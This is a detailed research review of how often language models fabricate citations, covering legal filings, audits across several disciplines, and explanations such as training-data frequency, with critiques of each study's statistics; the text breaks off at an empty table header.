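Court decisions supplement elicitation audits by documenting fabricated citations that people filed. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim, and their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The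 judge found that they had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of legal decisions from around the world that involve AI hallucinations in filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started it in April 2025, when he noticed how little data existed. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels decisions.

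A case normally enters the database only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin includes some decisions that discuss suspected AI use without confirming it. Most entries concern fabricated citations, but false quotations, misstated holdings and other AI-generated material also count. An entry does not have to involve a penalty.

The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. On 12 October 2026, it counted 2,184 cases in the database, 1,492 of them (68%) from the United States.

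| US entries, October 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | About 20 | 1% |

The number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries. The database contains little information about which tools people used. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes chatbots as the usual source, but only 117 of the lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers.

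### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so the 2,334 cases do not yield a rate. The count also depends on how many fabricated citations someone notices, how often a judge then mentions them in a decision, and how many of those decisions Charlotin finds.

Charlotin's database can grow by the same number of entries each year even if the number of filings with fabricated cases halves. Suppose that 10,000 filings in one year contain a fabricated case, judges discuss 10% of them in decisions, and Charlotin finds 90% of those decisions. The database gains 900 entries. If 5,000 filings contain a fabricated case the next year, but judges discuss 20% of them and Charlotin still finds 90% of the decisions, the database again gains 900 entries.

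Decisions that discuss hallucinated authority have probably become easier to find, because Westlaw now places a warning on them, usually within a day or two of adding them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which describes this practice, also reports about 720 federal and 340 state cases in Charlotin's data, although state courts handle far more litigation. Federal decisions are easier to search, which could account for much of the difference.

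Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is especially strong because court information is more accessible there. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for Britain, which he reported had reached 100 cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His total includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, a looser standard than Charlotin's. The US figures also don't show that people without lawyers are more careless than lawyers. Showing that would require knowing how many filings each group makes with AI, and judges may treat the two groups' mistakes differently.

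The trend during 2026 is also uncertain. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. But courts' decisions can reach the database months late, so the recent totals will probably grow. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but listed only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, which suggests that at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Earlier in the year, Liu and colleagues described steady growth in the number of filings with fabricated citations. That can be right even if the quarterly numbers have begun to fall, because 2026 already has more cases than all earlier years combined.

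## Audits in geoscience, geography, economics and the humanities

Researchers have run fewer audits outside medicine, law and computer science. Most of those audits date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced. Scholars in many of the other fields also cite books, reports and regional journals that databases cover poorly, which makes it harder to tell real works from fabricated ones.

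### Geography and the earth sciences

Terence Day, a physical geographer at Okanagan College in Canada, published one of the first tests in *The Professional Geographer* in 2023. He examined references from ChatGPT and concluded that they were fake, generated by prediction rather than drawn from known facts. His abstract gives no counts from which to calculate a rate.

In Fox News' *Catching ChatGPT cheaters*, Day suggests having students attach a DOI link to every reference so that a teacher can click it to check whether the work exists. But many books and reports have no DOI, and a fabricated reference can include a working DOI.

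Earth scientists appear to have published little on the subject since. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* includes climate science among its subject areas, but audits devoted to geology, hydrology or remote sensing seem rare, if any exist.

Retraction Watch's *Journal taking ‘corrective actions’ after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024) reports that an author used ChatGPT to update the reference list of a paper in *Environment and Planning E: Nature and Space*. The journal investigated and found incorrect references, but its editor, the geographer Krithika Srinivasan, said that none were "fabricated".

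### Economics and finance

Economists sort their research with the subject codes of the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, used these codes to write prompts for ChatGPT on every part of the discipline, at three levels of specificity. Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023), a post on a blog to which Buchanan contributes, gives examples:

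- **Level 1** asked for a summary of work in a whole category, in less than ten sentences, with citations from published papers.
- **Level 2** asked for the same on a well-known topic, such as technological change in developing countries.
- **Level 3** asked the model to explain something narrower, such as how the car industry was changing as the supply of electric vehicles rose.

Buchanan reports in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* that more than 30% of GPT-3.5's references and more than 20% of GPT-4's did not exist. At level 3, only 57% of GPT-4's references were real. Her summary does not give the total number of references, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error from it.

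Buchanan attributes the decline to the training data containing less about niche topics. That is plausible, but the level 3 prompts differed in other ways too. They used "explain" instead of "summarize", and the electric car example concerns recent events, which a model may know less about even when the question is broad.

The team repeated the prompts in April 2025 on GPT-4o with web search. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that at least a third of the references were not real and that the model sometimes cited sites such as Investopedia, although the prompt had asked for published papers. *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025), also from Economist Writing Every Day, recounts one reader's objection that the team had tested only GPT-4o, "arguably" a bad model. The objection is fair, since results from one model cannot show how web-enabled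 models perform in general.

In finance, Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, asked three chatbots for ten journal articles on each of 15 topics. They called a reference hallucinated if its title, authors, journal or year was wrong, so their results are error rates rather than fabrication rates. The rates were 20.0% for GPT-4o, 21.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 76.7% for Gemini Advanced, each from 150 references. On average, a faulty reference from GPT-4o had about two of the four details wrong, and one from Gemini had nearly three. Fabrication rates can't be calculated from these averages either, because an invented title under a real author's name received partial credit.

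The published margin of error for GPT-4o, 13.6% to 26.4%, was calculated as if the 150 references were independent. Treating each of the 15 topics as a single measurement widens it to roughly 8% to 32%. All three chatbots got every reference right on financial incentives, but on cybersecurity the error rate was 80% for both OpenAI models and 100% for Gemini. Every chatbot had higher error rates on newer topics, though the difference was statistically clear only for o1-preview, and only on the stricter of two scales. The topic labels are also slightly circular, because a topic counted as new if the real papers the chatbots cited averaged less than ten years old.

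Buchanan's finding about specific prompts agrees with a medical audit in which broad topics produced fewer hallucinations than narrow ones, although Erdem and colleagues write that the two contrast.

### Archaeology

The heritage researcher Dirk Spennemann has also repeated an early audit on newer models. Spennemann (2023), in *What has ChatGPT read?*, asked GPT-3.5 for lists of references on four topics and searched Google Scholar for all 560 titles. He classed 48.8% as invented and another 8.9% as "acknowledged as fictional". This second group seems to be a single list of 50 that ChatGPT had introduced with a warning that some entries might not be real.

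In early 2025, Spennemann asked three newer systems for 50 references on each of the same topics (*The Origins and Veracity of References ‘Cited’ by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2025).

| Topic | GPT-3.5 in 2023, references | GPT-3.5, fabricated | GPT-4o in 2025, fabricated of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeological theory | 115 | 28.7% | 1 (2%) |
| Cultural heritage management | 210 | 34.8%, plus 23.8% acknowledged as fictional | 3 (6%) |
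| Pacific archaeology | 125 | 66.4% | 8 (16%) |
| Australian archaeology | 110 | 84.5% | 8 (16%) |

The totals for heritage management and Australian archaeology are swapped here from the 2023 paper, because the three Australian lists add up to 110 and the percentages give whole numbers of references only after the swap. The 6% for GPT-4o follows from its overall rate of 10%.

DeepSeek R1 fabricated 7% of its references. ScholarGPT, a version of ChatGPT aimed at academics, did much worse, with only 47.8% of its references correct. ScholarGPT often gave real works the wrong publication year, either 2024 or 2025.

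Some of the improvement since 2023 comes from a change in the categories. The first study classed a reference to "Reckoning with ruins" by DeSilvey and Edensor as "confabulated" because the year, volume and pages were wrong, although the article is real and the journal was correct. The 2025 study had a separate category for such metadata errors, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 84.5% to 16% in Australian archaeology.

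Other references were outright fabrications, and some take specialist knowledge to catch. GPT-3.5 credited Best and Clark with a 2008 article on Guam in volume 7 of the *Micronesian Journal of the Humanities and Social Sciences*. Both authors and the journal are real, but the journal closed in 2006 with volume 5. An auditor who found no record of the article could easily have assumed that the database had poor coverage of a small regional journal.

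Spennemann found that every real work GPT-3.5 cited also appeared on Wikipedia or a sister site, and he suggests the model learned the references there. But well-known works tend to appear on Wikipedia and in many other places, so the model could have learned them elsewhere. A stronger test would also check how many real works that GPT-3.5 did not cite appear on Wikipedia or its sister sites.

### Invented works and invented DOIs

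Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, compared citations in what they call the natural sciences and the humanities. The natural science topics were only biomedical, and the humanities topics came only from philosophy or psychology. In the summer of 2023, they had GPT-3.5 write introductions to papers on five topics from each group, with a DOI for every reference, and then searched for each work and each DOI separately.

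GPT-3.5 fabricated references at about the same rate in both groups, but its DOIs were far less accurate in the humanities. From the counts, we can calculate how the same 102 references would have scored under three different tests.

| References that fail the test | Biomedical topics (55 references) | Philosophy and psychology (47 references) |
|---|---|---|
| No such work found | 15 (27%) | 11 (23%) |
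| No working DOI | 16 (29%) | 29 (62%) |
| DOI does not lead to the cited work | 37 (67%) | 43 (91%) |

GPT-3.5 appears to have fabricated much more in philosophy and psychology than in biomedicine if auditors rely on DOIs, but slightly less if they search for the works themselves, though that second difference is well within chance. At least 32 of the 36 real works in the humanities group would fail the strictest test, compared with at least 22 of the 40 real biomedical works. Mugaanyi and colleagues think the gap arises because humanities publishers have been slower to adopt DOIs and because scholars there cite many books and other works that lack them.

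The table in this paper is a better source to quote than the abstract, which gives the number of invented humanities DOIs as 42 out of 55 instead of 42 out of 47. The two also seem inconsistent about how far the invented DOIs were from the correct ones. The table gives an average edit distance of 64 for the natural sciences and 42 for the humanities, but according to the abstract the distance was greater in the humanities. Most DOIs are too short to need 64 edits, so the table's figures are probably similarity scores out of 100, which the software package used in the study normally produces. In that case, the abstract is right that the distance was greater in the humanities.

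### Library science and mixed subjects

The largest audit in this group comes from library science and checks only DOIs. Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025), in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, asked four models for articles about how people in ten countries seek and use information. They collected 3,451 references and looked up the DOIs in Crossref. About 64% of the DOIs failed, judging by the sample sizes in their statistical tests. The failure rate was around 50% for Britain and South Korea but above 80% for India and Bangladesh.

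Kim, Kipchumba and Min link the gap to national income and suggest that their figures are conservative, because they did not check whether a working DOI belonged to the cited article. But their method can also make real articles look fabricated. The prompts required a DOI for every article, so if a real article had none, a model had to leave it out, break the format or invent a DOI. Such articles may be common in some of these countries. The researchers cite a study of a Kenyan medical journal in which 45% of references had no DOI. They also counted a DOI as hallucinated if its Crossref record lacked essential details. Crossref is one of several agencies that register DOIs, so a valid DOI from another agency could fail as well. The results show that DOIs were less reliable for the poorer countries, but not how much more often the models invented articles.

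A smaller audit covered sociology and art history alongside three scientific subjects. In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each subject, as a student might for a final-year project (*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, 2025). Of the 400 references, 26.5% were fully correct, 33.8% partly correct and 39.8% wrong or fabricated. These figures combine all five subjects, so they are not rates for the humanities alone.

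Grok and DeepSeek gave no false references in this test, but with only 50 references each, their true rates could be as high as about 6%. The request was also easy, because any famous textbook could count among "relevant academic references in the field of Sociology". The chatbots tended to suggest more books than journal articles, and they fabricated articles more often than books. Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista also describe a test by Giray in which all ten articles GPT-3.5 cited were fabricated but all ten books were real. Fields that rely on books may therefore get fewer fabricated references from a chatbot, even though their real references are harder to verify.

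They also cite a library science study by Oladokun and colleagues, which found that 96% of references from GPT-3.5 and 94% of those from GPT-4o were false. The errors included wrong years and journal titles as well as invented sources, so these percentages seem to cover citation errors in general, not just fabrication.

### How real works come to look fabricated

Automated checks work best on recent English-language journal articles with DOIs. Much of the literature in geography, archaeology and the humanities lacks at least one of those features. A government report may exist only on an agency's website, and a database may list an edited book without its chapters. A regional journal may never have registered DOIs, and an older book may have several editions with different years and publishers.

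Title matching can also fail when a citation translates the title. Spennemann's 2023 paper cites a German web page called "Was kann ChatGPT für Kultureinrichtungen tun?" If an author gave only an English translation, "What can ChatGPT do for cultural institutions?", the title would fall far below the 90% similarity that Xu and colleagues require, even if the database held the original. These audits provide little evidence of how often this happens. Mugaanyi and colleagues, for example, excluded topics that were not in English.

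Poor indexing can make one field appear to have more fabricated references than another when their true rates are equal. Suppose that one reference in 200 is fabricated in each of two fields, and that a checker catches 95% of the fabrications. If it also wrongly flags 1% of real references in the well-indexed field and 10% in the poorly indexed one, it will flag about 1.5% of all references in the first field and 10.4% in the second, roughly a sevenfold difference.

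Manual checks of published papers have the same problem. The online publication Information Matters describes a check of more than 3,200 papers from 2023 to 2025 on AI in education and related subjects. The researchers found 69 papers with at least one reference they could not verify, but they note that incomplete details, unusual publications and simple mistakes may also be causes. Checking papers from before ChatGPT would show how common such references already were.

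## Which features of a field predict fabrication

Fabrication rates differ between subjects even when the same researchers give the same model the same request. The usual explanation is that a model can reproduce a work that appeared many times in its training text, but makes up a reference when it has too little to recall. This predicts more fabrication in fields where the literature is small, recent, little cited or hard to find online. These features tend to occur together, so audits that compare two fields can rarely show which one causes a difference in rates.

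Two results from Topaz and colleagues fit the explanation, though neither compares fields. First, in 50 of their 69 biomedical passages, the reference they removed was one they had already identified as fabricated in a published paper. The models almost never supplied the same fabrication again, and the average similarity between the new title and the old one was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. One would expect this if models make up each reference afresh, since they are unlikely to memorize a fabrication that appeared in print only once or twice. Second, whenever a developer had models of several sizes in the test, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. The rate was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. A larger model can store rarer details, although these two may differ in other ways too.

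### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize the explanation mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed to estimate how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements, each giving the authors of a paper. Of these, 850 concern papers that appear several times, and each of the other 150 concerns a paper that appears nowhere else. If someone deletes one statement at random, there is a 15% chance that the text no longer covers that paper at all. By the same logic, if people ask about papers in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 15% of their questions will concern papers that the text never covered. A model has nothing to recall in those cases. If it answers anyway, it will nearly always be wrong, because there are far more wrong author lists than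 right ones. With *s* facts that appear exactly once among *N* statements, the result is roughly:

error rate ≥ *s* / *N*

The full version subtracts small amounts for lucky guesses and sampling error. The number of papers that appear once is an estimate of how many papers are missing. The model may have memorised the papers that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The result holds even if every statement in the training text is true, but it depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text helps to work them out. This assumption is reasonable for a list of authors but less so for a volume number, which usually follows from the year. The questions must resemble the training text. The model must also be well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Models trained only to continue text are usually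 well calibrated, but further training can change this.

Finally, a model fabricates a citation only if it answers instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores higher on average than declining. How often a model fabricates therefore depends on how readily it answers as well as on gaps in its memory.

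The theory does not fit citation audits perfectly, because most auditors ask for papers on a topic and let the model choose which ones to name. It could avoid the gaps in its knowledge by naming only famous works. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala wrote that there is no statistical reason for this kind of training to cause errors about facts that usually appear more than once, such as references to articles and books. The theory can therefore account for errors about papers that the training text barely mentions, but not for errors about well-known ones.

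If a model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of mentions that are of papers appearing only once in its training text, then the size of a field matters less than how its citations are distributed. A large field with 10,000 mentions, 3,000 of them of such papers, would have a minimum error rate of about 30%, while a small field with 500 mentions, 50 of them of such papers, would have a minimum of 10%. A small discipline that keeps citing the same books could therefore be easier for a model than a large one with thousands of obscure articles. The audits do not measure this distribution directly and use rough substitutes such as citation counts.

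### Citation counts

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used citation counts to estimate how often a paper appears in training text. The analysis seems to cover the same 100 GPT-4.1 references described earlier, 17 of them fabricated. Each reference scored 2 if fully correct, 1 if the paper existed but some detail was wrong, and 0 if fabricated. References above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25, and the others 0.73.

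This comparison is partly circular. A work that does not exist has no citations, so a fabricated reference falls in the low group almost by definition. The published averages are consistent with 49 references above the median and 51 below. If all 17 fabrications are among the 51, the real references in that group average 1.09, and the gap between the groups shrinks by about 70%.

Niimi also measured how similar 81 of the real references were to the correct records. The similarity score correlated strongly (0.75) with the logarithm of the citation count. References to highly cited papers therefore tended to have more accurate details, but this does not show that a model fabricates more often when the relevant papers are obscure.

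Niimi seems to go too far in concluding that GPT-4.1 reproduces records almost word for word once a paper has more than about 1,000 citations. Only 15 of the 100 references were fully correct, so at least 34 of the 49 most-cited ones contained a mistake. The similarity measure compares meaning, so a wrong page number or co-author may hardly affect it.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) have much more data in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, the audit of 10,000 papers mentioned earlier. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper itself contained. They found a database record for 42.6% of the generated references. When they checked 100 by hand, all 42 with a record were real, but so were five of the 58 without one. The true share of real references is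 therefore nearer 48%.

More than 60% of the real references were among the most-cited 1% of works in their field and year, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists. GPT-4o also tended to repeat works, and 29% of the real references overlapped between different papers. An earlier study of GPT-4 by Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, used papers from four AI conferences and also found a preference for highly cited work.

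Algaba and colleagues also found that the real references the model generated had shorter titles and fewer authors than the works the papers cited. They expected this, because long strings are harder to learn and reproduce without a mistake. The matching rule may add to the effect, since it rejects a reference if the title is less than 90% similar.

These results show that the works a model recalls are usually famous, but the researchers never asked for a particular work, so we can't tell how often a model fails on an obscure one. Dahl and colleagues' legal audit started from real cases instead, and most of the models it tested made fewer errors about the most prominent cases.

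### Familiar and specialised topics

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* compares topics within a single discipline. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other limited to digital treatments. They chose major depressive disorder as a widely known and heavily researched condition, binge eating disorder as an intermediate case, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, as the least familiar. Every request asked for at least 20 references, preferably from the last ten years.

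| Disorder | General review, fabricated | Specialised review, fabricated | Both reviews, fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

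Depression had by far the lowest fabrication rate, as the frequency explanation predicts. The evidence that specialised requests cause more fabrication is weaker. The overall difference between general and specialised reviews could be due to chance, and only binge eating disorder showed a clear increase. Digital treatment of body dysmorphic disorder should have been the hardest of the six topics, since Linardon and colleagues put the number of clinical trials of digital treatments at more than 100 for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Yet the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder had a lower fabrication rate than the general one. In economics, Buchanan and colleagues found that specific prompts produced more fabrications, so the effect may vary with the subject or the prompt.

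The statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent, although they came from only six answers. The two answers on depression had the two lowest rates, which would happen by chance one time in 15. That is suggestive, but asking for each review several times would have made the result much firmer.

Familiarity also seems to affect how accurate the details of real references are. About 64% of the real references on depression were fully correct, compared with 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The paper's abstract gives 59% for body dysmorphic disorder, but the counts in its results come to 10 of 34.

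### Recent works

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 27.6% of references dated 2000 failed the title check, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The 13 models tested came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data could have included few papers from 2025. Almost any reference they dated 2025 therefore had to be either fabricated or an older paper with the wrong year.

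The increase in the fabrication rate over earlier years is harder to interpret because the year is the one the model wrote. A fabricated work has no true date, and a model may tend to give it a recent one. Suppose a model produces 100 real references, 50 from before 2013 and 50 from later, and 100 fabricated ones, 20 dated before 2013 and 80 dated later. The fabrication rate is then 20 out of 70 (29%) for the earlier period and 80 out of 130 (62%) for the later one, even though the model recalled the same number of real works from each.

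*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* sets the period in the request instead. When Naser asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, 74.1% of the references given from memory failed, compared with 55.0% when the request was for the most important and influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. However, the second request also explicitly invites famous papers, so the gap combines the effects of age and fame.

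The audit by Algaba and colleagues provides another check, because the researchers chose the papers that needed references and knew their dates. GPT-4o's share of real references stayed between 40% and 50% for papers from every year between 1999 and 2021. A model can suggest older classics for a 2021 paper unless the request excludes work from before 2020. Recency may therefore matter most when a request rules out older works, which would also fit the drop that Zhao, Tang and Qian saw when they required Claude Sonnet to cite papers from a recent span of years.

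### Differences between disciplines

Naser found the lowest failure rate in language processing and AI, at 26.6%. The rate was 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the difference to AI researchers posting much of their work openly online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. AI also has an unusually young literature, so the age of the works cannot explain this order. Indexing might partly explain it, because a request about earthquake engineering may lead a model to cite building codes and agency reports, which scholarly databases often lack. The rates also include papers that the models chose from lists, which probably makes the disciplines look more alike than if the models had answered only from memory.

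The paper concludes that discipline has a larger effect than the period requested, based on a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.193 for discipline and 0.115 for period. The second value appears to be a mistake, because a gap of 19.1 points between two groups of similar size gives a V of about 0.20. Dividing by all 69,557 references gives the published 0.115, but the other published statistics imply that the comparison covers only about 23,000. With the corrected value, the two effects are about the same size.

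Xu and colleagues compared 40 areas within computer science. The failure rate, averaged over the 13 models, ranged from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries, an area that includes research on citations. Both large audits found the lowest rate in language processing.

The areas with the highest failure rates varied by model. In hardware architecture, 99.2% of the references from Grok 4 Fast failed, but only 8.6% of those from DeepSeek did. If the amount of published text on a subject fully explained the failure rates, models trained on broadly similar material should have much closer rates. The example paper in each prompt may also have raised the rate for a whole area if it was easy to recombine, as Grok's references on artificial intelligence suggest.

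Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave a larger share of real references for papers in the humanities and social sciences than for papers in the sciences, including medicine and biology, which have a far larger literature. They attribute part of the difference to the older works that scholars in the humanities and social sciences cite. GPT-4o's real references also included slightly more books than the papers' own reference lists, and famous books probably appear in many more places than a typical article. These results fit the version of the frequency explanation in which the distribution of citations matters more than the size of the field.

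Philosophy had the fewest papers in the sample, only 15, so Algaba and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 papers from every discipline. The differences between disciplines remained, so unequal sample sizes do not explain them, although the figure for philosophy is still imprecise.

A newer model also shows large differences between disciplines. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked the model for 20 references for each of 1,000 papers from the same collection. They did this at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model does before it answers. At low effort, the average share of references they could verify ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across disciplines. High effort raised the share in every discipline, by between 1.8 and 12.0 percentage points.

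An unverified reference in this study is not necessarily fabricated. At low effort, about two-fifths of the unverified references were possible matches that narrowly missed the criteria. The humanities and social science groups are also small, with 12 and 13 papers.

Individual papers differed even more than disciplines did. At low effort, Mobini and colleagues could verify an average of 42.6% of references for the 124 papers with the worst results and 96.6% for the 194 with the best. A discipline's average is therefore a poor guide to what a user will get from one request.

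### Neurons linked to errors

Chen and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by examining about 1.77 million neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They use "field" to mean a part of a reference, such as the title or the year, so their results are about types of error and do not compare disciplines.

For each part of a reference, the researchers measured how much every neuron contributed while the model processed that part. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible and repeated this on 20 random halves of the data. They kept the neurons that the classifier selected more than 60% of the time and whose activity was associated with more errors. This left 30 to 224 neurons per part.

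To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers had the model generate new references while they switched the neurons off or multiplied their activity by four. The table shows how often each part of the references was correct.

| Part of the reference | Neurons selected | Model unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
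| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Multiplying the neurons' activity by four lowered accuracy for every part of the citation. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the share of correct author lists to zero and the share of correct DOIs to 2.4%. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so the drop could come from disrupting the model in general.

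Switching off the selected neurons raised accuracy by about six points each for titles and authors, hardly changed it for DOIs, and slightly lowered it for years and venues. Each test used roughly 100 references, too few to distinguish a six-point gain from chance. The comparison with random neurons looks better, but switching off a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop that may be partly noise.

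The study identifies neurons whose activity correlates with errors, but gives only weak evidence that switching them off would reduce fabrication. It also cannot explain why disciplines differ, because all 50 topics came from computer science. To connect these neurons with the frequency explanation, researchers would have to test whether they are more active on topics that rarely appear in the training text.

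### Separating the causes

Fabrication rates can differ between disciplines even if the discipline itself has no effect. Suppose a model fabricates 30% of references to older works and 70% of references to recent ones, whatever the subject. If 80% of its history references are to older works, its fabrication rate in history is 38%. If only 20% of its engineering references are to older works, its rate in engineering is 62%. The 24-point gap is due entirely to the age of the works cited.

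The effect of open access is just as hard to isolate. Naser reports that between 77% and 92% of each model's confirmed references were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole. The more accurate models tended to have higher shares, and Naser suggests that they learned more from open papers. A simpler explanation is the lists of candidate papers that Naser supplied. GPT-5-mini has both the lowest failure rate and the highest open-access share (91.8%), and most of its references probably came from those lists. Its share may therefore reflect what was on the lists more than what the model remembers. The same problem affects the high citation counts of its references.

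To separate these causes, researchers would need to start with real works instead of a model's own citations. They could give each discipline the same mix of old and recent, famous and obscure, and open and subscription works, all of which should date from before the models' training ended. They could then remove each reference from a passage that cites it, as Topaz and colleagues did, and ask the model to fill the gap. They would need to record whether the model gave the original work, gave another real one, fabricated a reference or declined. People would have to search by hand for every reference that the software failed to match, so that poor indexing did not inflate a discipline's fabrication rate. The sample would also need many different passages from each discipline, since repeated answers about the same passage add little information.

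Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how often a work appears in training text. A paper with 100 citations may be famous in mathematics but unremarkable in medicine, and blogs or textbooks may mention a work far more often than its citation count suggests. Researchers could instead count mentions directly by using a model with published training text, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

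The strongest test would be an experiment in which researchers invent several thousand bibliographic records and assign them at random to different disciplines and dates. They would insert each record 1, 10 or 100 times, also chosen at random, into the training text of a small model, and then ask the model for those records. Any difference in recall between the three groups would have to come from frequency, and any difference between disciplines at the same frequency would need another explanation.

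## Whether newer models fabricate less

Comparing rates from different studies doesn't establish a trend, and can support opposite conclusions about progress. The medical audits suggest a large improvement, from 69% for GPT-3.5 to 7.1% for ChatGPT-5, although web search may explain part of it. Other studies suggest no progress: Walters and Wilder found a rate of 55% for GPT-3.5 in 2023, and Topaz and colleagues found almost the same average across 26 models in 2026. But those 26 models include small ones and some from 2023. Studies that gave an older and a newer model the same requests and checked the answers in the same way provide better evidence.

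### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* is an early comparison of two model generations. In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a short literature review on each of 42 topics, from the purpose of Stonehenge to the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for at least five scholarly sources per review and searched for all 636 works cited. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual publication. GPT-3.5 fabricated 121 of its 222 references (55%), and GPT-4 fabricated 74 of its 414 (18%). The share of real references with a substantive error also fell, from 43% for GPT-3.5 to 24% for GPT-4.

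GPT-4 fabricated fewer references even though it cited more, averaging 9.9 references per review, up from 5.3. Real references rose from an average of 2.4 to 8.1 per review, while fabricated ones fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

GPT-4 fabricated 18% of the journal articles it cited, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5, and 8% of the books, compared with 23%. Its lower overall rate was not due to citing kinds of source that are easier to recall, because with GPT-3.5's mix of sources the rate would still have been about 17%. Both models fabricated 70% of their book chapters, although GPT-3.5 cited only 10 chapters and GPT-4 only 23. The topics were broad ones that first-year students might write about, so both models might do worse on specialised subjects.

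### Newer and larger models in the same family

Naser's audit in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* includes two pairs of older and newer models and two pairs of smaller and larger ones. The table gives the share of references that failed the check at a strict cut-off of 80 and at a lenient cut-off of 65. The lenient figure is closer to a true fabrication rate. The last column gives an upper limit on the failure rate for references from memory, calculated by assuming that all of the roughly 3,030 papers each model chose from supplied lists passed.

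| Comparison | Failed at 80 | Failed at 65 | Upper limit from memory, at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
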